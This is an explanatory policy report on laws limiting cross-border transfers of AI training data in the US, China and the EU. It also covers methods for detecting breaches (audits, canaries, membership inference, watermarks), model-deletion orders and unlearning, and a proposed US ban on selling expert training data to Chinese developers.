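A separate 2024 law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The Federal Trade Commission sent brokers warning letters in February 2026, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Warns Data Brokers, Issues Consumer Refunds, and Finalizes Labor Enforcement Order*. Licata reports that 33 brokers told California they had sold data to, or shared it with, buyers tied to those four countries in 2025. Some of those transfers may have been legal, because California's form doesn't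 use the federal thresholds.

### China's "important data"

China's restrictions on data exports depend on both what a dataset contains and how many people it describes. A company needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before it exports any "important data". Under the draft technology catalogue, the export of a model trained on such data can also be restricted. Companies also need an assessment to export large volumes of personal data. MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026) gives the limits as one million non-sensitive records or 10,000 sensitive ones since the start of the year. Below those limits, companies can usually use a standard contract or get certified instead.

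In March 2024 the regulator relaxed these rules. Legal60's *China Releases New Regulation On Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2024) reports that companies exporting non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people a year became exempt, up from a limit of 10,000 in an earlier draft. Xinhua's *China issues regulations on cross-border data flows* (2024) reports that companies also need not declare their data as important unless an authority has notified them that it is or has published that designation.

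Companies still sometimes have to guess whether their data counts as important. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) calls the designations "spotty" and warns that regulators are very likely to treat data on critical minerals or key components in technology supply chains as important. The process can also be slow, as it was for satellite images, which are useful for training vision models. CGTN's *China completes first remote sensing data export security review* (2026) reports that China completed its first export assessment for them only in May 2026, after years in which companies struggled with overlapping rules and couldn't tell how sensitive their images were.

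Most applicants pass China's data-export security assessments. MLex's *China completes 298 data-export security assessments by March, regulator says* (2025) reports that 44 of the 298 completed assessments involved important data and that seven of those 44 failed. The regulator approved a smaller share of individual items, 325 of 509. Chik's *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers* reports that most failures in 2024 came from missing consent, so the regulator was mainly enforcing privacy law. These figures leave out companies that never applied because they expected a refusal. Enforcement has since become stricter, and Privacy Laws & Business' *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* (2026) describes cross-border transfers as one of the most visible enforcement priorities.

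China may place further restrictions on training data. Dagher reports that the commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers of their key training data, though Reuters' account of official talks with the three companies doesn't mention such restrictions.

China has separate rules for human genetic material. Foreign organisations may not collect it there or take it abroad themselves, and they need a Chinese partner for research that uses it. The partner must notify the authorities and give them a backup copy before sharing genetic data with a foreign organisation. Sharing genome sequences from more than 500 people can require a security review. Since July 2023, clinical records, medical images and protein data have been excluded from these rules, but the general data laws still apply to them.

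### Tesla's training videos

Some laws also require companies to keep data on servers inside the country, a requirement known as data localisation. China imposes this on operators of critical infrastructure and on carmakers that hold important data. In January 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that China would not let the company send its driving videos abroad for training, and that the US government would not let it train in China.

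Tesla instead used public internet video of Chinese streets, combined with a simulator. The original videos were hard to replace because they showed local signs and habits. Tesla released its driver-assistance software in China the next month, and some drivers reported that the cars strayed into bus lanes. The two governments had not kept the product off the market, though they may well have made it worse.

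### The EU's rules and the TikTok fine

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area, even if the data is a single person's record. A company has three main ways to make such a transfer. It can send the data to a country whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate, though the Commission has made no such finding for China. Otherwise, it can sign standard contractual clauses with the recipient, after checking that local law won't stop the recipient from following them, or rely on a narrow exception such as explicit consent.

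In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for data transfers to China. Most of the data had stayed on servers outside China, but TikTok staff in China could access it remotely, and the regulator treated that access as a transfer. TikTok had not shown that the data was protected to European standards in China. The regulator ordered TikTok to stop the transfers unless it complied within six months. TikTok appealed, and an Irish court let the transfers continue in the meantime.

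The objection in the TikTok case would also apply to a developer in Beijing who logs in to a European hospital's server to train a model, though the case itself wasn't about AI training. A case closer to AI followed in June 2025, when Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. DeepSeek sent German users' conversations to China, and its privacy policy allowed it to train on them. The commissioner imposed no fine.

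### How much training data the laws reach

Nobody has published a measurement of what share of useful training data these laws cover, but the training recipe for Olmo 3 gives a rough idea. The US rule does not cover any of the public text used in pretraining, and it would have let a Chinese developer buy the model-written maths problems used later in training. The share is therefore close to zero for a general language model.

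The GDPR covers personal data even when it is public, including a name on a web page. But the EU's highest court held in 2003 that putting someone's details on a website is not in itself a transfer abroad. A Chinese crawler can therefore collect the page without the site's owner having made such a transfer, though other parts of the GDPR may still apply to the crawler's operator.

The laws matter much more for models trained on hospital notes, genomes, faces or the movements of cars. One of the Justice Department's examples of a prohibited transaction is a US self-driving company selling its cars' location data to its Chinese parent to develop AI. Hospital notes like those used to train the NYU Langone model would also be covered.

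How much a developer loses under a data transfer restriction depends on what data it can find at home. China has far more patients than the United States, so a Chinese developer loses little general medical knowledge without American records. It does lose data on American insurers, American hospital procedures and genetic variants that are rare in China. A developer in a small country would lose more because it has fewer records of its own.

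The US rule also does not cover some of the most dangerous biological data. It excludes information about a pathogen even when that information is part of a human genetic dataset, so it would not stop the sale of new measurements of how a virus infects human cells.

| | United States | China | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest dataset covered | 101 genomes or 10,001 health records | Any important or sensitive personal data; otherwise records of 100,000 people | One person's record |
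| After removing names | Still covered | No longer personal data if truly anonymous, but may still be important data | Outside the rules if truly anonymous |
| Remote viewing from abroad | Counts as access | Counts as an export | Counts as a transfer |

### Taking the names out

The US rule applies even to anonymised or encrypted data. Licata's evidence for this approach includes a New York Times investigation of 50 billion supposedly anonymous location points from 12 million Americans. Reporters used them to follow a senior defence official home from the Pentagon. Anyone with such data can usually identify a phone's owner from the house where it spends every night and the office where it spends every day.

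The EU's GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data. Replacing each name with a code usually isn't enough to make data anonymous, because someone with the key can reverse it. But in September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. A developer buying coded hospital notes could rely on that ruling, provided patients can't be identified from details such as rare diseases or unusual dates.

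Anonymisation can protect patients reasonably well without limiting capability, because a model learns as much about treating pneumonia whether or not the record names the patient. The US approach is therefore better for denying a rival the data, although the department chose it to stop spying.

### Training where the data is

A foreign developer may not need to receive the data, since the simplest arrangement is to log in to the holder's server and train there. The US rule stops this for bulk data because its definition of access includes reading data through a cloud platform. Security measures such as encryption don't count when deciding whether a deal involves access.

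The developer could instead send its training code to an American hospital, whose staff would run it and return only the finished model. The rule doesn't directly address this. The closest example is a chatbot that a Chinese company's US subsidiary trains on Americans' health records and then licenses to its parent. The department calls the licence illegal because the chatbot can reproduce the records and the subsidiary should know that, but it adds that licensing a chatbot does not necessarily involve access to the training data. A model that can't reproduce the records could therefore probably be sent to China with the capabilities it gained from them.

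The US program's main weakness as a limit on capability is that a Chinese company's US subsidiary can usually buy the records within the United States, because a company organised solely under US law counts as a US person even if a Chinese company owns it. The subsidiary can't send the records to its parent, but it may be able to share a model trained on them. European regulators also decide case by case whether a trained model still contains personal data.

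Controls on chips now close part of the gap. The November 2026 rule on remote computing also applies when a data centre provides "significant" computing power to a company whose ultimate parent is based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could stop a subsidiary from training a leading model in the United States, but specialised models need much less computing power. Training a model the size of NYU's (1 billion parameters) on a trillion tokens would take about 0.5% of the compute used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model.

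### Security gains and research losses

The strongest evidence for these laws concerns espionage. Licata recounts that in 2023 researchers at Duke University posed as foreign buyers and paid 12 to 32 cents each for records on nearly 30,000 US service members, including home addresses and health conditions. In April 2026 US Central Command confirmed reports that adversaries were using commercial location data to target or watch American forces in the Persian Gulf. No privacy setting would have prevented the Duke purchase, because the brokers already had the data and were free to sell it.

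The argument about AI capability has much less support. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page lists AI development among the uses the department wants to deny to adversaries and describes the program as "effectively export controls". But the department's published explanation of the rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), mostly argues that AI helps a hostile government pick targets out of bulk data. A rule can reduce that danger without making any foreign model less capable.

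The harm to research is easier to document in individual cases than in total. In 2018, Finland's public health institute stopped sending data to a long-running diabetes project with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) because of the GDPR. European science academies reported in 2021 that such problems were widespread, partly because US federal agencies could not legally sign the EU's standard clauses. In April 2025, the NIH barred researchers in the six countries of concern from its controlled-access databases, which hold genetic data and cancer records.

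The Data Security Program exempts work done under federal grants, and it lets an American researcher share genetic data with a Chinese co-author if no money or other benefit changes hands. It prohibits the same exchange if a Chinese university pays for the study and receives the data in return. The distinction makes sense for stopping purchases, but a model trained on the data would be equally capable whether or not anyone had paid for it.

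Geneticists often avoid transfers by analysing each country's data locally and pooling only the statistical results. This protects participants and lets international studies continue. If a government also let researchers train models locally and share them abroad, it would preserve more research, but a rival could then learn from records it could not buy.

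## Detecting a breach and enforcing a restriction

A developer that breaks a data restriction leaves few visible signs. The training files are on private servers, and the finished model contains no list of its training data. An inspector can start with what the developer has published, move on to its internal records, and then test the model. Data sellers and employees may also know about the breach.

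### What developers have to publish

Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content, even if they release the parameters for free. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must include. A developer must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used of the same type, such as text or images. It must also list the top 10% of the web domains it crawled, by amount of content. If it trained its model on the outputs of another general-purpose model on the market, it must name that model.

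The requirements for private data are much looser, to protect trade secrets. A developer has to disclose that it licensed text from rights holders, but not from whom, and it can describe most other private datasets in general terms. An accurate summary would therefore reveal distillation from Claude, but not which vendor supplied a set of expert-written tasks.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical example. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top size band. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, and it doesn't specify the snapshots. Instead of listing domains, it gives categories such as academic repositories and government resources. It names three of its own models as sources of synthetic data, but also mentions third-party models without naming them. It gives a crawling period that starts around March 2013, more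 than two years before OpenAI existed. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, however, puts the start of data collection at about 2018. An outsider can't tell whether the two dates describe different things.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty took effect. Many more appeared around the start of enforcement in August. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally from the same project, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. It grades GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The Swiss model Apertus gets an A and an A+, so a developer can fill in the form properly. The tally includes no summary from Moonshot or Alibaba. According to AI Accountability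 Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can also inspect models, but its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission has ruled out checking whether a developer trained on a particular work.

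Since January 2026, California's disclosure law, AB 2013, has required a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed them. OpenAI complied with five short paragraphs covering all its systems, while Anthropic's version is more structured, according to Goodwin (2026). The law has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its unfair competition law.

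Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it compels speech and destroys trade secrets. In its complaint, quoted in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), xAI called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a judge refused in March to suspend the law, and that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November.

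A developer is unlikely to admit to a breach in a public summary, but the summary still helps an inspector because it puts the developer's claims on record, and a leaked invoice or an employee could later contradict them. However, rivals could also learn from detailed public disclosure which data to buy, which is counterproductive if the restriction is meant to slow them.

### Confidential audits

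Hausenloy and colleagues propose that developers above a certain size, and the vendors that supply them, report their full datasets to a government auditor. The auditor could search the files for restricted material and compare the vendors' sales with the developers' purchases.

A dishonest developer could hand over a cleaned copy. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe ways to check that the declared data really produced the model. One of them works like this:

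1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model and records a digital fingerprint of the data used in each segment.
2. The auditor picks some segments at random and repeats them, starting from the saved model and using the declared data.
3. The result should match the next saved model, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. If it doesn't, the developer's account is wrong.

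Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer used forbidden data in 20 of them. An auditor who repeats 100 segments has an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20. This takes a tenth of the original compute, or about $275,000 for the larger Olmo 3 model. If the forbidden data went into only one segment, the chance falls to 10%. Small datasets mostly go into post-training, so an auditor should check all of that stage and only a sample of pretraining.

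The developer could still train a second, undeclared model on the forbidden data and then train the declared model on its outputs. Audits also require legal power over the developer, which an American regulator doesn't have in Beijing.

### Canary strings

Without access to records, an inspector has to test the model itself for signs that it was trained on the restricted data. This is easiest if the data's owner planted a canary, a random string that appears nowhere else. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting canaries in hazardous documents and registering them with a regulator, which would privately tell developers to exclude any document containing one. This would help honest developers filter their data, but a dishonest one could delete the string and keep the document, so canaries meant to catch cheating have to be kept secret from developers.

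The data's owner generates 1,000 random strings, plants one in the data as a secret canary, and keeps the other 999 private. The inspector then measures how well the suspect model predicts each string. If the model never trained on the data, the planted string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, which gives the test a well-defined false-positive rate that few other tests have.

But models often fail to memorise a canary. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted made-up sentences in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Sentences of about 100 tokens that appeared 1,000 times were moderately detectable. A test could tell a planted sentence from an unplanted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shorter sentences repeated 100 times were not detectable. Developers such as the Olmo team also remove duplicates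 from training data, which could eliminate many of the repeats.

### Membership inference

If nobody planted anything, an inspector can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to judge whether it trained on a particular document. The simplest statistic is the model's average loss on the document:

L(x) = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(x_i)

Here n is the number of tokens and p(x_i) is the probability the model gave token i after reading the tokens before it. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they have seen. But they also have a low loss on simple or repetitive text, so better tests compare the suspect with a similar model that didn't train on the document:

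score = L_reference(x) − L_suspect(x)

If the reference model's loss is 2.4 and the suspect model's is 2.1, the score is 0.3. The inspector treats any score above a chosen threshold as a sign that the suspect model was trained on the data being tested.

This worked on older, smaller models that went through the same data many times. Large models use more data and fewer passes, so each document leaves a weaker trace, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. A 1,000-word article would make up about one part in four billion of Olmo 3's pretraining text. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) adds that text in the training set overlaps heavily with text outside it. A model may predict an unseen news report well because it was trained on ten others about the same event.

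Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested these attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data was public. The attacks barely beat guessing for most model sizes and kinds of text. Some earlier results had looked better because researchers compared old training documents with newer documents that weren't in the training data, so those results partly reflected the documents' dates.

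Fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace because developers use less data and often repeat it. Even so, *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that detection methods caught only about 1% to 8% of training examples when they wrongly flagged 1% of other examples. Random guessing would also catch 1%.

### Testing a whole dataset

Dataset inference combines weak signals from many documents. The owner needs two similar groups of documents, one that the developer may have used and one that nobody outside could have seen, such as unpublished drafts. If the suspect model predicts the first group consistently better than the second, it was probably trained on the first.

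Suppose training shifts the average score by only a tenth of the normal spread between documents. That is far too little to judge one document, but with n documents in each group the difference, measured in standard errors, is

z = 0.1 × √(n/2)

With 1,000 documents per group, z is 2.2, and a value at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 80 tests. With 5,000 per group, z is 5, which would occur by chance in about one in 3.5 million. Maini, Jia and colleagues used this approach in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) and correctly distinguished training data from held-out data in different parts of a public text collection, with no false positives.

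The same arithmetic also magnifies any other difference between the groups. If the unpublished drafts are slightly rougher than the published articles, a model trained on neither will also predict the articles better, and with 5,000 documents that gap will look like near-certain proof that it was trained on them. The test suits a vendor that can set aside a random tenth of its tasks before selling the rest, but a newspaper that has published everything has no such group to compare.

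### Traces of watermarked text

A model's maker can prepare for distillation by watermarking its outputs. In a common method, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves at each point in the text, and the model slightly favours one half, called the green tokens. A student trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference. If an innocent model would choose green tokens half the time, and a suspect chooses 5,200 in 10,000, then

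z = (5,200 − 5,000) / √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4

A model not trained on the restricted data would score that high about once in 30,000 tests. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, reached a false-positive probability below 1 in 100,000 when only 5% of a student model's fine-tuning text was watermarked. They had access to the student model's parameters, so the result applies best to open-weight models.

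A distiller can weaken the trace by having another model paraphrase the answers. A positive result also doesn't show how the developer got the text. It may have come from ordinary web pages, which is how DeepSeek said OpenAI answers got into its pretraining data.

### Why a 1% error rate can mislead

Even a test with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false accusations if few developers are guilty. Suppose an inspector screens 1,000 models, 10 of which trained on forbidden data, with a test that wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test will wrongly flag about 10 models on average, so if it misses even one of the 10 violations, most of the models it flags will probably be ones that followed the rules.

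| Share of guilty models caught | Guilty models flagged | Innocent models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is guilty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.5 | 9.9 | 5% |
| 50% | 5 | 9.9 | 34% |
| 90% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |

Even if a test caught every guilty model, the chance that a flagged model was guilty would still be about 50%. Cutting the false-positive rate helps far more. At a rate of 0.01%, the 90% test would flag 0.1 innocent models on average, and a flagged model would be guilty 99% of the time.

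The inspector can also narrow the search first. If invoices or tips point to 100 models, 30 of which broke the restriction, the test that catches half of those 30 will flag 15 of them and 0.7 compliant models, so about 96% of flagged models will be real violations. Membership tests are therefore better for confirming a lead than for finding one. Running many tests on one model creates the same problem as screening many models, since 500 document tests with a 1% false positive rate will produce about five false hits on a compliant model.

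### Duties on sellers and rewards for insiders

Sellers can provide leads because they know whom they supplied. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a know-your-customer duty, under which a data vendor would verify each large buyer's identity through independent sources, keep records of the sale and report the buyer to the government. Banks already do this to prevent money laundering. Regulators would set thresholds by the amount and type of data.

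To be useful, the duty would have to cover the buyer's owners and any resale, because a restricted developer could otherwise buy through a subsidiary or a broker. It would also have to count separate purchases together, as the US Data Security Program does. Checking identities is practical for a vendor with a few dozen customers, but not for a website with millions of readers.

Hausenloy and colleagues also want developers and vendors to protect datasets as carefully as model parameters, with encryption, limits on staff access and security audits. A vendor can put different canaries in each customer's copy, so that it can trace a leaked file to the customer it came from. Hausenloy and colleagues would introduce canaries first, then reporting and customer checks, and mandatory security last and only if necessary. That order keeps early costs down, but it seems wrong for data that only a few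 companies hold. The Mercor breach could have put such data beyond anyone's control in a single day, and reporting rules introduced later couldn't restore that control.

Employees often know more than an outside test can reveal. The EU's AI Office launched a whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers. In the United States, people who report sanctions violations to the Treasury can receive 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. Under similar terms, an informant would receive $2 million to $6 million from a $20 million fine for an illegal data sale. Rewards would work best for a vendor's sales and finance staff, who know the customers. An engineer in China might be tempted too, but would risk prosecution at home.

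Enforcement can deter evasion without catching everyone. For example, if a restricted dataset cost $10 million, a legal substitute cost $40 million, and the fine were $100 million, evasion would stop being cheaper than the substitute once the chance of detection reached 30%. A fine the government can't collect has no deterrent effect, which is a serious problem with foreign developers.

### Orders to delete models

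Deleting training data doesn't change a model already trained on it, so the US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes ordered companies to delete their models too. In 2019 it told Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' data, though the company had already gone bankrupt. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum had to delete facial-recognition models built with its users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

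These were specialised systems, and deleting them cost far less than deleting a leading language model would. European privacy regulators have a similar power. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates them, said in December 2024 that a regulator may order the deletion of a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data.

A deletion order is also hard to verify, because someone could keep a copy of the parameters on a few hard drives. And the order doesn't automatically cover models trained on the deleted model's outputs, so a regulator would have to name those models in the order and find them.

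### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. The reliable methods have to be planned before training. For example, a developer can train separate modules on separate datasets, as in FlexOlmo, and later remove one. Most models aren't built that way, so developers have to adjust the existing parameters until the model stops giving the unwanted answers.

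Unlearning often leaves the knowledge in the model's weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried to remove a set of facts from a model with several unlearning methods, then fine-tuned the model on some of those facts and tested it on the others. It recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the others. If unlearning had removed those facts, training on different ones should not have brought them back.

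Sometimes recovery doesn't require further training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, compressed unlearned models by storing each parameter with fewer digits, a routine way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after. These methods had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding undid much of the change.

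A more expensive approach seems to work better. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foster and colleagues (2025) suppressed the unwanted knowledge in a model, then trained a partly scrambled copy of the model on the suppressed model's outputs. The copy resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much compute. At that ratio, cleaning the larger Olmo 3 model would cost $1.7 million to $2.2 million, not much less than retraining it would.

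All of these methods need a clear description of what to remove. A regulator can write test questions about a virus, but a model trained on forbidden legal tasks may have gained a general skill in drafting contracts, which it could also have learned from lawful examples. Nobody has a reliable way to remove only the part of that skill that came from the forbidden data.

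## A worked case: banning sales of expert data to Chinese developers

In September 2026, Ibrahim Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale, proposed that the United States ban its data vendors from selling expert-written tasks and training environments to Chinese AI developers. These look easier to restrict than most training data because few companies hold them.

### What the ban would cover

The president would sign an order under IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law, that treats selling "AI development services" to China and the other countries of concern as an emergency. The Justice Department would then add these services to its Data Security Program, which already restricts sales of Americans' personal data. Under the new rule:

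1. American vendors could not sell covered data directly to any Chinese developer on a government list.
2. A second list would name the kinds of data covered, from reasoning written by experts to training environments. Officials would keep both lists up to date.
3. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to establish who really owns the customer and what it will train with the data. A vendor that ignored obvious signs would be liable.
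4. Open-source environments and datasets available to the general public would stay legal.

The rule would target data made to a customer's specification, which Dagher treats as a service. This approach is meant to satisfy the First Amendment and avoid the Berman Amendment, which bars the use of IEEPA to restrict finished "informational materials". But EconoTimes reports that vendors can also offer standardised datasets to several buyers, and that ready-made data may save Chinese developers time in testing training methods. These datasets aren't public, but they aren't made to a customer's specification. Chinese developers could keep buying them if the rule left them out, but covering them would give vendors a better defence in court than they would have for custom data.

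### Government contracts or Chinese customers

*Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports a narrower demand, which Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, made nine days before Dagher's article. McCaul wants vendors to give up US government contracts if they also help developers that the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. He accused vendors of selling "our best human expertise" to such companies. The story names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, none of which responded to it.

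McCaul's condition would influence only vendors that value government work more than their Chinese customers. According to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), Surge's contracts with the US Army and Air Force were small, and Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July. AfterQuery, which earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, would need a very large government contract to replace that revenue. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that one of the four companies got only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from China.

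That company was Mercor. In November the newsletter ChinaTalk reported, from data it had reviewed, that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two rival vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, had joined the public criticism of Mercor's Chinese sales by 4 December. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that the company has Chinese clients but said they account for less than 1% of its revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

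Both percentages could be right if Chinese sales have grown more slowly than the rest of the business. 茄子 reports that Mercor expected its revenue to reach a rate of $2.8 billion a year by the end of 2026, so 1% would still be $28 million a year. The company doesn't seem to be leaving the Chinese market, since The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it plans to open an office in Asia to win more clients, including Chinese developers.

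### No ban by early December

Apparently, by early December the president had not issued such an order and no member of Congress had introduced a bill to ban the sales. But political attention has grown. *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) describes an October report that calls the sales a national security risk. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee published the results of a joint investigation, which found that American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC models".

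The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains that the investigation was mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models. No heading in the report's recommendations mentions data sales. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly to avoid new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. A ban on selling expert data to Chinese developers would risk angering both industry and Beijing.

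### What Chinese developers would lose

The first of the five questions is how much capability the buyers would lose, and the evidence conflicts. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes Surge's environments greatly improved one of Moonshot's models. But a data vendor told 硅星人Pro that Moonshot rarely buys outside data, and that MiniMax only recently began setting up a purchasing process. Moonshot may have bought a few useful environments in 2025 and little since.

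In Mercor's own test, expert tasks raised a Qwen model's success rate from 16% to 27%. The test did not compare these tasks with a Chinese vendor's, so it doesn't show how much a ban would reduce performance. Losing access to Mercor would lower the success rate by about two percentage points if the Chinese vendor's tasks would have raised it to 25%, but by about nine if they would have raised it only to 18%.

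A ban wouldn't affect data that Chinese developers have already bought. 硅星人Pro reports that a developer can rework 100,000 purchased examples into perhaps 300,000. According to ajing (2026), Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, claimed that the March breach at Mercor had also made an "incredible amount" of advanced training data available to China. But nobody has shown publicly that a Chinese developer obtained it.

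### The price of a substitute

Suppose the six largest Chinese developers spend $500 million a year with American vendors, as Forbes reported, and could buy equally good data at home for k times the price. If they have no cheaper option, the ban costs them

burden = $500 million × (k − 1)

Chinese developers spend far more than this on computing. Alibaba, for example, announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year.

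| Chinese price compared with American | Yearly bill | Added burden on all six | As a share of Alibaba's yearly plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | $750 million | $250 million | 1.4% |
| 2 times | $1 billion | $500 million | 2.8% |
| 5 times | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | 11% |

Alibaba could afford any of these increases, but a smaller company might struggle. MiniMax spent about $189 million on research and development in 2024. An equal share of the $500 million burden would be $83 million, or 44% of that spending, though MiniMax probably buys much less than an equal share of the data.

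The burden depends heavily on how much of the $500 million buys data that the rule would cover. If only $100 million does, the three burdens fall to $50 million, $100 million and $400 million. Evasion would also limit the burden. If a foreign middleman would supply the American data at 1.5 times the original price, developers wouldn't pay a Chinese vendor five times as much, and the burden would be at most $250 million even if the rule covered all $500 million.

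### If the substitute is late

Chinese vendors might match American prices but need time to match the quality. In that case, how much a ban hurts Chinese developers would depend on how much warning they get. The Data Security Program took effect about 13 months after the president signed the order that led to it. A similar delay would give Chinese developers time to stock up on American data and train their own suppliers.

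In the table below, the substitute costs no more than the American data, and each month without it costs the six developers $100 million (an invented figure) in lost sales and delayed work.

| Time Chinese vendors need | Warning before the ban | Months without good data | Cost, paid once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 months | None | 9 | $900 million |
| 9 months | 13 months | 0 | None |
| 24 months | 13 months | 11 | $1.1 billion |

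A government that wants to keep a technological lead should care more about the months of delay than the money. The ban would delay Chinese developers only in some areas, because they could still train on public code, problems that software can check, and the expert tasks they already have. To cause even this delay, the government would probably need an interim rule that took effect the day it was announced.

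### A continuing supply

The proposal does well on the fourth question, lasting value. A vendor can't easily sell the same material to one customer twice, so after delivering tasks in one branch of law it has to move on to another. Developers also test their models to find what the models still can't do, then order data to fill the gaps. A ban would end that service as well as the sale of files.

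Mercor estimates that the industry has produced only 2% to 5% of the data that leading laboratories need, according to 硅星人Pro. Mercor benefits if people believe this, but if the estimate is even roughly right, a ban would mostly withhold data that doesn't exist yet. Old tasks would still help a developer that is catching up, so the ban's effect would grow over time.

### Catching an illegal sale

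The fifth question is whether anyone would notice a breach. Dagher argues that enforcement is practical because vendors have only a handful of well-known customers. There are also few enough vendors to monitor, since ChinaTalk named nine in connection with work for Chinese laboratories.

The penalties could easily outweigh the profits. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so a $10 million sale would bring in about $3.3 million after direct costs. IEEPA allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $20 million here. If the chance of that maximum fine were above about 17%, the sale would lose money on average, even without the threat of prison.

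Small orders would be harder to catch. The Information reports that individual teams and researchers at some AI laboratories make their own contracts with data start-ups, worth from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. An order at the low end of that range, placed by a Chinese team through a new company in Singapore, could look like ordinary business. An American regulator also has no power to make a developer in Beijing retrain its model.

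### Routes through other countries

Chinese developers have worked around American rules from abroad before. TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Singapore and Malaysia while technically complying with the chip controls. Under a ban on data sales, checks on who owns the buyer would catch a sale to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, but they wouldn't stop a foreign vendor, such as Australia's Appen, from selling to Alibaba directly.

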